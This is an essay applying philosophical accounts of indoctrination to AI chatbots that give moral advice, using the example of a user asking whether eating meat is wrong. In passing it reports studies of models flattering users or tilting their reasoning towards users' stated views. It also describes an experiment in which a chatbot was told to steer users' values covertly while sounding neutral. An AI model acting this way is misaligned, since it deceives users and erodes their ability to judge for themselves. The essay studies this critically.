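# Moral education, indoctrination and the open future: what they imply for AI systems that shape users' values

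## What indoctrination means and why it is compared with AI advice

Indoctrination is teaching that wrongs the learner by the way it fixes beliefs or values. Most philosophers of education would accept roughly this definition, but they have argued for more than sixty years about what the wrong is, using cases from schools, churches and families. The question now also arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them moral questions. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* opens with the example of whether to tell a friend about a cheating boyfriend. Many people who ask such questions seem satisfied with the answers.

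An AI adviser is a general-purpose language model that a user is consulting on a moral question. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides how it should answer. If a schoolteacher can wrong a pupil by the way she settles the pupil's values, a developer can perhaps wrong a user in the same way. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment that found the effect its title describes, which suggests that the worry has some basis.

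### Indoctrination and its neighbours

Moral education is the wider term and covers any deliberate effort to give someone moral beliefs, habits, feelings or powers of moral reasoning. A father who makes his son return a stolen toy to the shop is giving moral education, as is a teacher who runs a class debate on lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) describes two main traditions. One, from Kant through the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, focuses on the principles behind moral judgements. The other, from Aristotle, works through habit and the example of admirable people. Plato went further and wanted children to grow up among good buildings and pictures, which he thought would draw them towards reason without their noticing. Much moral education therefore influences children before they have reasons they could weigh, and few people would call all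 of it indoctrination. Merry, in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, complains that critics of indoctrination often fail to distinguish it from moral education.

On most accounts, indoctrination damages the learner's autonomy, the capacity to form, examine and revise one's own view of how to live. How much examination autonomy requires is debatable, and Merry requires fairly little. On his account, an autonomous person can understand the reasons she acts on and can consider changing her opinions in light of evidence against them. She need not do this all the time or be open-minded about everything, and she can still count as autonomous if she fails to do it in one setting, such as her elderly mother's house. Merry thinks killing should almost always be avoided, but he hopes his children will still be able to consider cases in which it may be justified, such as euthanasia.

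Nearly all upbringing and advice would fail a much more demanding standard, because nobody has time to check everything they act on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often respond that a person can rely heavily on what others know and still count as thinking for herself. So asking a person or an AI system for advice does not in itself reduce autonomy.

Plain instruction passes on knowledge or ways of doing things, as when a teacher drills a class in the multiplication table. Rational persuasion offers reasons and leaves the other person to judge them. Manipulation is usually classified as neither persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates it with Irving, who wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans. He first tries to persuade her by giving her reasons. When they fail, he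 manipulates her by making her feel guilty, or by getting her to doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his.

Irving, however, is after a single decision, which can be settled by the evening, whereas indoctrination concerns what the learner goes on believing. Ranalli's *Indoctrination* gives the example of students who must attend classes on the existence of God and are penalized if they challenge what the instructor tells them. Indoctrination is not sharply separate from manipulation or from giving reasons, since an indoctrinator may well manipulate and may also give reasons. Philosophers also disagree about how to define both manipulation and indoctrination.

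### How a neutral word became a reproach

An American educator in 1900 could have said that he indoctrinated his pupils without giving offence. Lang (2007), in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project*, draws on an earlier history by Mary Anne Raywid and finds that "education" and "indoctrination" were synonyms until a decade or two into the twentieth century. A 1901 dictionary defined indoctrination simply as "instruction, formal teaching". In 1909 the educationist Elwood Cubberley recommended that schools implant in immigrants' children, so far as possible, an Anglo-Saxon conception of righteousness, law and order.

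The meaning of "indoctrination" changed with the philosopher John Dewey and the progressive education movement, which centred schooling on pupils' own interests and enquiries instead of implanting ideas in them. By 1915 Dewey was attacking authoritarian schooling for breeding docility and submission, and the progressives came to use "indoctrination" for teaching that treats the child as a means and takes away the child's right to judge between ideas. Some religious educators were not persuaded. The Catholic writer W. I. McGucken answered in 1937 that nobody objects when schools indoctrinate children with the multiplication table and love of country, so he would not apologise for doing the same with ideas about God. His critics liked to quote this as if he were using the word in its new sense, though he meant the old one.

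Dewey wanted schools to promote democracy, but if instilling a religion is indoctrination, it is hard to see why instilling democracy is not. He answered that teachers can drill into students only what is automatic and unreflective. Democracy needs citizens who reflect and judge, so a democratic society cannot secure itself by indoctrinating them. Charlene Tan, a later critic, reads him as recommending a self-correcting form of indoctrination. A developer that trains a model to favour honesty or fairness can expect the same objection.

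*The concept of indoctrination* recounts how the word became more pejorative later in the century, as it came to be associated with propaganda and brainwashing. Lang argues that liberal educators constructed this criticism, without conspiring, and that it serves to defend one ideal, the individual who reasons for himself, rather than reflecting a discovery about teaching. If he is right, people who do not share that ideal have less reason to accept tests that rest on it. But the origin of a criticism does not determine whether it is justified, and people who are not liberals can also object to losing the ability to notice their own mistakes.

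By the 1960s philosophers mostly took it for granted that "indoctrination" was a term of reproach, and asked what exactly was being condemned. John Wilson wrote in 1964 that indoctrination represents to most of us "something pernicious, though we are not quite sure what". Thomas Green, writing at about the same time, was a partial exception, since he thought indoctrination was justified in some cases, such as teaching a very young child about the danger of a hot stove. In the analytic debate that followed, participants tried to work out when the word properly applies. Lang's bibliography on indoctrination lists about 150 articles and books, and *Concepts of indoctrination* (1972) has essays by many of the main participants, among them Wilson, Green, Antony Flew, J. P. White and Ivan Snook.

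The debate produced four criteria for deciding whether teaching is indoctrination. The intention criterion is based on what the teacher is trying to bring about, the content criterion on what is taught (for instance, whether it belongs to an ideology), the method criterion on how the teacher gets the belief across, and the outcome criterion on the state the learner ends up in.

Writers combine these criteria in various ways. Green's account of wrongful indoctrination already combined method, intention and outcome, Snook defined indoctrination by the teacher's intention alone, and Ranalli's recent survey sorts the theories by content, method and outcome only. *Another Look at Indoctrination*, from 1983, objects that the debate over method, content and intention had left out the learner's experience. Two other concerns, each with its own history, accompany the four criteria. One is Joel Feinberg's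 claim that children have a right to an open future, and the other is the question of what a state may legitimately teach its citizens.

### How training gives a model moral leanings

A language model gets its moral leanings in stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models with only this training already represent five kinds of moral concern separately, and that later training selectively rearranges this structure.

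The developer's choices are more direct in the later training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies questions with answers for the model to imitate. In preference optimisation, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question, and training pushes the model towards answers like those they picked. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard methods all ultimately depend on such human labels, or on a model that simulates them. If annotators prefer a reply that condemns factory farming to one that treats it as unimportant, their preference becomes part of the training signal.

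*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly training changes the values a model expresses. The researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models questions that call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration, at many points during training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change. One Llama model, trained on real conversations with an older chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, with most of that shift occurring in the first tenth of the training. The same base model, trained on synthetic task instructions meant to teach general instruction-following, hardly moved towards neutrality and became 15 points more likely to answer in support. Preference optimisation afterwards changed little, because the paired answers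 in the usual datasets express much the same values. It could shift the model's answers when the researchers built pairs that differed in their values.

Training can also enlarge an imbalance that nobody chose. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixing the groups' majority answers in eleven proportions from 0 to 100 per cent. When models answered the training questions directly, they favoured one group more strongly than their training data did. If 70 per cent of the examples took one group's side, the model typically took that side in more than 70 per cent of the answers that matched either group. The effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering, and the lean was weaker but still present on questions outside the training. A second round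 of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers could undo a lean, while other methods often left much of it in place. Both teams worked with small open models, of eight billion parameters at most, so the size of these effects in large commercial systems is uncertain, but there is much less doubt that the developer's data and methods push the answers one way or another.

A developer therefore cannot avoid choosing values for its model. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes AI alignment as determining which values AI systems should abide by and finding ways to build them in. Training a model to stay neutral on moral questions is also a choice of this kind. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not make every influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about manipulation with the example of a passenger on a crowded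 subway car. He cannot help bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for the same job out of the closing door.

So the developer, like a teacher, has to decide which subjects to teach directively, meaning with the aim of leading the learner to one particular answer, and which to hold back on. This choice matters because, according to *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), principles built into the models may reshape the morality of the people who talk to them.

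### A question about meat

An adult who has eaten meat all her life asks an AI adviser whether eating meat is wrong. The adviser says it is, because most meat comes from animals that suffer badly before slaughter, she could eat well without it, and it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small benefit. She thinks the argument over, finds no objection, and changes her view.

Nothing in the story so far shows that anyone has wronged her. People change their minds about meat after reading a book or arguing at dinner, and nobody complains of indoctrination. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, classifies a changed position as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the model's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents her own values. That is sensible as a first cut, but it relies on the user's feeling,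 and Green held that successful indoctrination leaves that feeling intact, so that the learner wrongly thinks she holds her belief on the evidence.

To judge this case, we would need to answer a different question for each of the four criteria. Did the developer intend the model to turn people against meat, or did the lean come from data that nobody had checked? Is the wrongness of eating meat the sort of claim that anyone may teach as settled? Did the argument engage her judgement, or did it persuade her by being fluent? If she came across a good reply next month, could she take it seriously?

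Philosophers framed these tests for classrooms, so their wording can wrongly condemn or wrongly excuse a model that takes the teacher's place. A criterion transfers to AI advice only if its reason for condemning a teacher also applies to the AI. *The concept of indoctrination* attributes to McClellan the view that indoctrination is a counterfeit of teaching, which shares the outward properties of teaching and, like counterfeit money, subverts the institution that gives it its point. Schools exist so that pupils learn, and the indoctrinator uses the school's authority for something else. The woman who asked about meat is not a pupil, but McClellan's complaint still applies to her adviser if advice also has a purpose that a counterfeit could subvert, such as helping the person who asks to see what she has reason to do. Without such a purpose, calling the adviser's answer indoctrination would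 condemn it without McClellan's reason for doing so.

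## How a person asking an AI for moral advice differs from a pupil

Unlike a pupil in a compulsory ethics lesson, the woman who asked about meat chose her adviser, asked her own question and could stop whenever she liked. But the AI talks to her in private, fits its answer to what she has typed, and advises a very large number of other people on the same day.

### How many people ask, and how often they follow the answer

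More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which the Chinese technology site IT之家 published after an OpenAI press briefing in December. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claims more than a billion for its assistant. However, TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns against comparing monthly counts with OpenAI's weekly one.

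Only a small part of this use involves asking for advice on how to live. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues, examined a sample of a million conversations with the company's model Claude from March and April 2026. In about 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76 per cent of these. Ethics was one of five topics that made up the rest, so it was the main topic of at most about 1.4 per cent of all the conversations.

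That figure misses a good deal of moral advice. The researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a question about leaving a sick husband would probably count as a relationship question. They also excluded requests for opinions in general terms, so "Is eating meat wrong?" would not have counted, although "Should I stop eating meat?" would have.

Other measures give very different numbers because they count different things. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), an earlier study by Miles McCain and colleagues, drew on about 4.5 million conversations from spring 2025. It classed 2.9 per cent as "affective use", according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). Financiarul's *De ce poate fi privit ChatGPT ca o autoritate* (2026) cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 49 per cent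 of messages sought information or advice of any kind.

The share of people who ask for advice is also higher than the share of conversations that involve it, since someone who asks for advice once a week may use the same chatbot for fifty other things. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 per cent of participants said they asked a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12 per cent said they never did. The sample was only 121 people, 43 per cent of whom used chatbots several times a day, so it is a poor guide to the general public. But if one in a hundred of ChatGPT's weekly users asked it a moral question, that would still be 12 million people a week.

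People seem to be asking AI for moral advice more often. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,000 prompts from public datasets and found that people increasingly treated models as authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a survey of American Latter-day Saints in which acceptance of AI advice on personal ethical dilemmas rose from about 25 to 42 per cent in a year.

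*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether people act on an AI's advice, using a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants spent twenty minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. For high-stakes advice, the figure was still above 60 per cent.

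But 59.5 per cent of the hobby group also said they had followed advice from their chat. Much of the headline figure may therefore reflect a general willingness to follow friendly suggestions, or to say one has. The trial relied on self-reports and did not test moral views. People probably find it easier to accept advice to go to bed earlier than to accept that the way they have eaten for thirty years is wrong.

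An older experiment, described in Vox's *Please don't turn to ChatGPT for moral advice. Yet*, did concern a moral judgement. Researchers gave 767 Americans ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, so the researchers could show each side to a different group. People's judgements moved towards the advice they had read, though they said they would have judged the same way without it.

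### The two situations compared

The last column of this table shows whether each difference makes influencing the adult's values easier or harder to justify than influencing a pupil's.

| Feature | Pupil in a school | Adult asking an AI | Influence is ... to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity of judgement | Still forming | Formed, with experience to test an answer against | Easier |
| Compulsion to attend | The law requires attendance and the teacher gives marks | None | Easier |
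| Perceived authority | A known person in a known post | A fluent system whose workings she cannot follow | Harder |
| Length of the relationship | Months or years | Minutes, unless she keeps coming back | Easier for one question, harder for a habit |
| Rival sources | Parents, classmates, other teachers | Anyone she chooses to ask | Easier if she asks them |
| Privacy of the exchange | A roomful of witnesses | Usually no witnesses | Harder |
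| Tailoring to the individual | Mostly one lesson for the whole class | An answer fitted to her words and perhaps her history | Harder |
| Accountability of the teacher | Parents and the head can question the teacher | The developer is responsible, but remote | Harder |
| Learners per teacher | A class, or a few classes | Up to a billion or more | Harder |

Of these rows, maturity and the freedom to leave most excuse the AI adviser, because a classroom is dangerous when pupils lack them. A seven-year-old may have no earlier view of meat to compare with the teacher's, and she cannot walk out. The woman has decades of meals and arguments to draw on. If the adviser tells her that she could easily eat well without meat, she can check this against her own budget and kitchen.

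Some people have less choice than she does. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes people who used AI for spiritual questions when they had no accessible human guide. Nobody compels these people to ask, but if they stopped using AI they would have no adviser.

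#### Authority without a person behind it

Pupils know things about a teacher that help them discount his authority, such as that Mr Jones is a vegetarian and gets carried away. An AI adviser gives its user few such clues. In an essay summarised by Financiarul, the anthropologist Webb Keane and the computer scientist Ambuj Tewari argue that people see chatbots as authorities partly because chatbots are opaque, and compare this to how people have treated oracles. Scientific American cites a review which found that people take advice more readily from someone they perceive as an expert, and adds that this perception can be wrong.

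Many users resist this tendency. Most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, though the same study found that attitudes change once people see how good the advice can be. Some discussants in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* objected to AI having any part in shaping moral beliefs, while others said it helped them step back from their first emotional reaction.

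An AI's authority matters more as its relationship with the user lengthens. *Who's in Charge?* describes real conversations, some of more than 200 exchanges, in which users repeatedly asked the model whether what they were doing was okay. The model judged their spending, dating and drug use, and users often adopted its verdicts as their own standards without independent moral reasoning. This is much closer to schooling than a single question about meat is.

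#### Who else hears the answer

Access to other sources of advice is a strong defence of AI advice, provided that people use them. WGCU's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) reports a poll of 1,011 American adults, in which 11 per cent of AI users had sought spiritual guidance from it. The pollster said that people remain much more likely to turn to family or friends for counsel. The report also describes a retired audiologist who asks AI to set out different Christian views of the end times. AI influences him, but he checks its answers against the Bible, a standard it did not supply.

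It is harder to know how many people do as he does. In Anthropic's sample, 22 per cent of those seeking guidance mentioned having tried another source of support. The true share is probably higher, since nobody has to mention it. But having friends does not help much if the person always prefers the AI's advice. In polling reported in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026), more than half of the British adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family.

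In a classroom, someone may challenge the teacher without being asked. If the teacher says that farm animals feel no pain, a farmer's daughter can object, and another child may repeat the remark at home, where a parent may dispute it. A private conversation with an AI lacks these accidental checks. Privacy lets people ask what they would be ashamed to ask in front of others, a benefit that schools seldom offer, but it also means that a bad answer may be seen only by the user, who is the person least able to recognise it.

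It is hard to hold anyone to account for an AI's moral advice because the conversations are private. A parent can complain about a named teacher to the head, who can sit in on the next lesson. A handful of companies hold the data on how people use AI, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in describing a pilot that let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. The groups chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome results, but they saw only aggregated categories, not the conversations themselves. This protected users' privacy, but it also meant that no outsider could read what Claude had told a particular person about, for example, eating meat.

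One advantage developers have over schools is that they can correct a fault everywhere at once. Anthropic reports that, when giving relationship guidance, its Claude Opus 4.7 model was sycophantic (agreeing with or praising the user too much) about half as often as its predecessor. No education ministry could change so many teachers so quickly. However, Anthropic chose which fault to correct and used its own model to measure the improvement. A developer's mistakes can also spread just as fast, and having one adviser for so many people raises a political problem.

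#### An answer made for one person

Good tutors tailor their teaching. A teacher who knows that a pupil cares about animals but worries about her grandfather's farm can start from those concerns, and so can an AI. But tailoring can change the conclusion as well as the starting point, which makes it harder to justify.

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) reports on 48,000 simulated conversations about moral dilemmas with four leading models. When the simulated user stated a view, the models shifted their reasoning towards it by up to 6.5 per cent on average, adjusting their justifications as well as their verdicts. Reordering the user's points for and against changed the judgement in 13 to 22 per cent of cases. So if the woman had begun by saying that she saw nothing wrong with meat, she might have received a somewhat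 different argument, with no sign that her remark had produced it.

Agreement of this kind hardly looks like indoctrination, since it leaves people's views unchanged. Myra Cheng, the lead author of another study, said in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that AIs giving advice do not, by default, tell people they are wrong. In Anthropic's sample, Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The harm is that the user believes someone has checked her view when the AI has mostly repeated it.

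Tailoring may also make advice that steers people in a particular direction more effective. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the model participants' personal details raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The effect is small, and the advice may have suited them better. But the model had only a few questionnaire answers, while a commercial assistant may remember hundreds of conversations.

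### "Adults consent and can leave"

The woman chose to ask whether eating meat is wrong. She wanted an answer, she can ignore it, and she can go elsewhere if she dislikes being influenced. Someone might dismiss the whole comparison with a pupil on these grounds, and part of that objection is plainly right. By asking, she invites reasons that may change her mind, just as she would by buying a book called *Against Meat*. An adviser that gives her those reasons does nothing behind her back.

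The book's conclusion, however, is printed on its cover. To consent to influence on her values, and not just to receiving an answer, she would need to know comparable things about the adviser: that its answer may influence her, roughly which way it leans on this question, and whether it will adapt its argument to what she says. If the developer had deliberately trained it to turn people against meat, she would need to know that too.

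Users often lack even the first of these. The people in the ChatGPT experiment denied an influence that the researchers could measure. Cheng and colleagues also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chat histories. These people were often unaware of how much they used AI as an oracle, and said they were dissatisfied with the habit once they saw the analysis. The sample was small, and people who volunteer their chat logs may be unusual, but the participants' reaction is evidence against the claim that they had agreed to it all along.

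The second condition can fail by design. In the experiment behind *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the researchers instructed the chatbot to sound neutral and never to state which way it was guiding the user. Someone who agrees to talk with such a system has agreed to a conversation about morals but not to the steering, because she has no way of knowing about it.

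A defender of the quick reply can object that this standard is too high. Nobody knows all the causes of a friend's opinions, and if consent required such knowledge, most conversations between friends would be wrongful. This seems right as an objection to full disclosure, and the woman does not need an account of the training data. She needs to know about as much about the model's leanings as she knows about a friend's, so that she can allow for them. A plain statement that the model tends to produce arguments against factory farming, and that other thoughtful people disagree about eating meat itself, would give her most of what she needs.

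Warnings alone may have less effect. Luettgau and colleagues told participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution, and three quarters still reported following it. We cannot tell from the trial how many of them ignored the warning and how many were cautious but judged the advice to be good.

The freedom to leave has a similar limit. It protects the woman from an adviser that bores or offends her, because she will notice and go, but it does little against influence that she enjoys or does not notice. She also keeps her new belief after she ends the conversation, as a pupil does after class.

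### When the user is a child

Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks the same question about meat. The two features that did most to excuse the adviser are weaker or absent, because her judgement is still forming and an adult may have chosen the system for her. The conversation is still private and tailored to her, and the developer is still remote. Her position is very close to a pupil's, and a rule that would be fussy for adults may be reasonable for her.

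Whether an AI's user is literally a pupil depends on the product. If a school sets work on an AI tutor, the pupil has to use it, and what it tells her carries the school's authority. The school should then be responsible for the tutor's moral teaching, as it is for a textbook's. This is harder with a tutor because it writes a new reply each time, so a parent can't read it through like a textbook. Somebody would have to test it on contested questions beforehand or review what it has told pupils.

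Children are not compelled to use a companion app, but attachment to it may influence them more strongly than compulsion would. Zhao, in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, warns that children can become attached to systems with humanlike features or habit-forming designs, and that current designs give them little help in managing the relationship. A child who is attached to a companion has a motive for agreeing with it that is unrelated to its arguments. Connected toys may reach children too young to understand a warning. A parent who buys such a toy consents on the child's behalf without knowing what it will tell the child.

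Zhao adds that AI systems build detailed profiles of children to predict their interests, and that this can damage children's capacity for critical reflection. She thinks adolescents are especially exposed because they are still working out who they are and want their peers' approval. She considers the large platforms' safeguards limited, and cites the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025.

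Existing age rules mostly address dangers other than influence on children's values. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before online services collect personal data from children under 13. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, sets rules for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must remind them that they are talking to a machine and should take breaks, and must guard against sexual content. Neither law prevents a chatbot from telling a child every evening that her family is wicked for eating meat.

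This does not mean that children should be kept away from moral conversation with AI. In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), the philosopher Jon Rueda favours more protection for children because they are still developing their autonomy, but he thinks good tools could improve their moral abilities. Zhao worries that protection alone can stunt a child's independence, and wants systems that children can question and contest.

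Parents also have a stake in a child's moral education that nobody has in an adult's. A family that raises cattle or avoids meat for religious reasons may object to what a teacher has told their daughter about eating meat, and they can go and see the teacher. If she heard it from a companion app, they may not find out about the conversation.

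## What the teacher intends

Parents who go to see a teacher about what she told their daughter will probably want to know what she was trying to do. According to the intention criterion, whether she indoctrinated the girl depends on her intention. She was educating the girl, perhaps clumsily, if she wanted to start her thinking about meat, but indoctrinating her if she wanted to settle the matter in the girl's mind for good.

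### Hare, White and Snook

The English philosopher R. M. Hare proposed this criterion in "Adolescents into Adults" (1964), a reply to John Wilson, who had defined indoctrination as teaching uncertain beliefs as if they were certain. Hare objected that parents cannot avoid doing that. A three-year-old cannot follow an argument about why she should not hit her brother, so her parents rely on example and plain instruction, and Hare did not want to call this indoctrination. *The concept of indoctrination* recounts that he admitted he might sometimes use the same methods and teach the same content as a German author whose rhyme he quotes. The difference was that the German wanted the child to go on taking its morality from its elders even after they were dead, while Hare wanted it to think for itself as soon as possible.

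An aim like this becomes apparent over years. *Recent Discussion of Moral Autonomy and Moral Training* (Baker, 1991) quotes Hare's description of the educator and the indoctrinator. The educator waits and hopes for his pupils to start thinking, and has not decided in advance that any of their thoughts are dangerous. The indoctrinator watches for signs of trouble and is ready to suppress it. In the end the educator is pleased to find himself talking to an equal who may disagree with everything he has ever said.

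Two teachers each tell a class of seven-year-olds that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer for it. One expects the children to come back with objections in a few years and looks forward to hearing them. The other hopes that none of them will ever doubt it, and plans to change the subject if anyone does. The two lessons would look the same on a recording, but only the second teacher seems to wrong the children. The criterion explains why, without implying that everyone who teaches a small child to be kind does wrong.

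J. P. White came to the subject through teaching liberal studies at a technical college, where he worried that he was passing on his political beliefs however carefully he stuck to the facts. In a 1967 essay he distinguished four aims a teacher may have. She may want the child to repeat some words by rote, to believe that a statement is true, to believe it so firmly that nothing will shake the belief, or to believe it only if the child comes to see good grounds for it. White counts only the third aim as indoctrination, whether or not the statement is true or important. A teacher who fixes in a boy's mind that Melbourne is the capital of Australia, and keeps him away from atlases, is indoctrinating him.

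Ivan Snook thought White's account was nearly right but counted too many people as indoctrinators, since a teacher may want her class never to forget that seven eights are fifty-six. On Snook's definition, someone indoctrinates if he teaches a proposition "with the intention that the pupil or pupils believe P regardless of the evidence". This excludes the arithmetic teacher, who wants the children to believe firmly but doesn't want them to hold the belief whatever the evidence shows. "Regardless of the evidence" could describe someone who believes without any reasons, or someone who has reasons and ignores better ones on the other side. The second reading is closer to what worried Snook's contemporaries.

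We cannot find out what a teacher intends just by asking him, because an indoctrinator may lie, or may sincerely believe that he only wants his pupils to understand. White proposed watching how the teacher responds when a pupil questions one of the basic claims. A teacher who really wants understanding will not fob the pupil off with a bad argument. Snook likewise allowed that method and content can be evidence of intention. He admitted that a charge of indoctrination would be hard to prove, but did not regard this as a fault in the definition.

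### Teachers who do it without meaning to

William Casement's *Another Look at Indoctrination* contains three invented cases in which, he argues, pupils are indoctrinated although nobody intended it. In the first, a teacher plays devil's advocate for the view that killers should be killed, expecting his students to attack it, but some of them simply accept it. In the second, a teacher presents three views of stealing and means to let the class choose, but his own preference shows, and some pupils adopt it because they are in awe of him. In the third, a lesson on the morality of slavery leaves the class believing that white southerners are bigots. The teacher did not mean to convey this and probably never learns that he did.

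An AI adviser could easily repeat the second and third of these. It might give the woman who asked about meat an answer that covers both sides but always puts the arguments against eating it a little better. Or it might answer her question fairly but leave her with a belief she never asked about, such as that farmers are cruel or that morality is only a matter of adding up suffering.

White had already objected to extending the word "indoctrination" to unintended cases. He argued that if I indoctrinate someone whenever they pick up a false belief from something I do, then I may be indoctrinating people whenever I do anything intentionally. Casement replied that the pupils in his cases end up in the same condition as pupils whose teacher intended that result. He thought "miseducation" was too vague a name for that condition, so he preferred to distinguish intentional from unintentional indoctrination.

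White and Casement disagree partly about terminology, since they could agree on everything that happened in the slavery lesson and still disagree about whether to call it indoctrination. But they also want to use the word for different purposes. Casement wants to identify pupils who need help, for which the teacher's intentions don't matter, while White wants to know whom to accuse. It seems possible to accept Casement's description of the pupils and still agree with White that their teacher does not deserve the same blame as a propagandist.

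The sincere believer is a harder case for White and Snook than the careless teacher. *Intention Is Not Enough* (Burtt, 2007) describes a teacher so sure of her religious views that she thinks any possible evidence would support them. She therefore gives reasons and evidence for everything she teaches, and does not intend anyone to believe regardless of the evidence. But she also chooses what her pupils look at and how to frame it, and they trust her. They come to hold her views in a way that an outsider would recognise as closed to contrary evidence.

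Baker describes a secular version, in which teachers learn a stock of arguments from educational authorities, along with stock answers to objections. They pass these on to pupils, believing they are helping them to think. Baker's example is "values clarification", a classroom method that its supporters promoted as a way to avoid indoctrination. He suspects that teachers who used it were indoctrinating pupils into the idea that values are a matter of personal taste.

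People who train language models are at least as likely to resemble Burtt's teacher as Hare's German. An annotator who prefers answers that condemn factory farming thinks they are better answers, and isn't trying to make anyone's belief unshakable. But if thousands of annotators share her view, the model may still frame the subject as she would, with the objections she would think of and the replies she finds convincing.

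Snook could account for some indoctrination that seems unintended, because he defined intending broadly. He counted a result as intended if the teacher either wants it or foresees that her teaching will produce it. He agreed that it would be odd to say that a man who types on an IBM machine intends to add to IBM's profits, even if the man foresees that he will. But if a pacifist buys a product only because it is cheap and convenient, and foresees that her purchase will help the company make weapons, we would hold her partly responsible for the weapons. Snook thought that when a result matters morally, we treat foreseeing it as intending it.

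He refused to include results that a teacher could have foreseen but did not. Any teacher could foresee that some pupil will accept what she says uncritically, and he feared that all teaching would then count as indoctrination. This seems too lenient towards careless teachers. A driver who reverses without looking is to blame for hitting a child, even if it never occurred to him that a child might be there. The wider rule also doesn't turn all teaching into indoctrination, provided that it covers only what results from the teacher's own conduct. If she has told the class that people disagree about eating meat and has encouraged them to argue, a pupil who still accepts her opinion without question has not been badly taught. But a teacher who insists to seven-year-olds that her opinion is a plain fact should have foreseen that they would accept it uncritically.

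### Whose intention counts when an AI answers

In a classroom, the aims that matter are usually the speaker's. Critics objected to White that a teacher can indoctrinate without knowing it. He answered that such teachers are "unwitting tools" of the real indoctrinator, who may be whoever designed the curriculum. Each teacher's part can be harmless alone, and the purpose becomes visible only when someone puts the parts together. An AI adviser is at the end of a similar chain, and several parties could be in the curriculum designer's position.

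#### The developer

Developers now publish a good deal about what they intend. *Claude's Constitution*, first published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. The company says it wants Claude to have good values, by which it means genuine care and practical wisdom rather than a fixed set of correct answers. Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. In the January text, Anthropic also asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and be wary of promoting its own views. Claude should normally withhold its own opinion on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as abortion. Whether to eat meat is plausibly another such question.

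An essay on Anthropic by the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, describes OpenAI as relying on a specification and a set of adjustable personalities. In the February 2025 version of this specification, the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models never to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. It counted outright manipulation, selective emphasis and the omission of some viewpoints as steering.

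If these documents are sincere, neither company has the aim that Hare, White and Snook condemn, and Anthropic's stated aim is close to that of Hare's educator. But White would not accept avowed intentions on their own. A company may also have other aims that conflict with the published one. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the commentators ask what happens when Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to being a trustworthy source, for instance when a user wants to compare Claude with a competitor. They welcome the constitution's publication but think that the constitution avoids this question.

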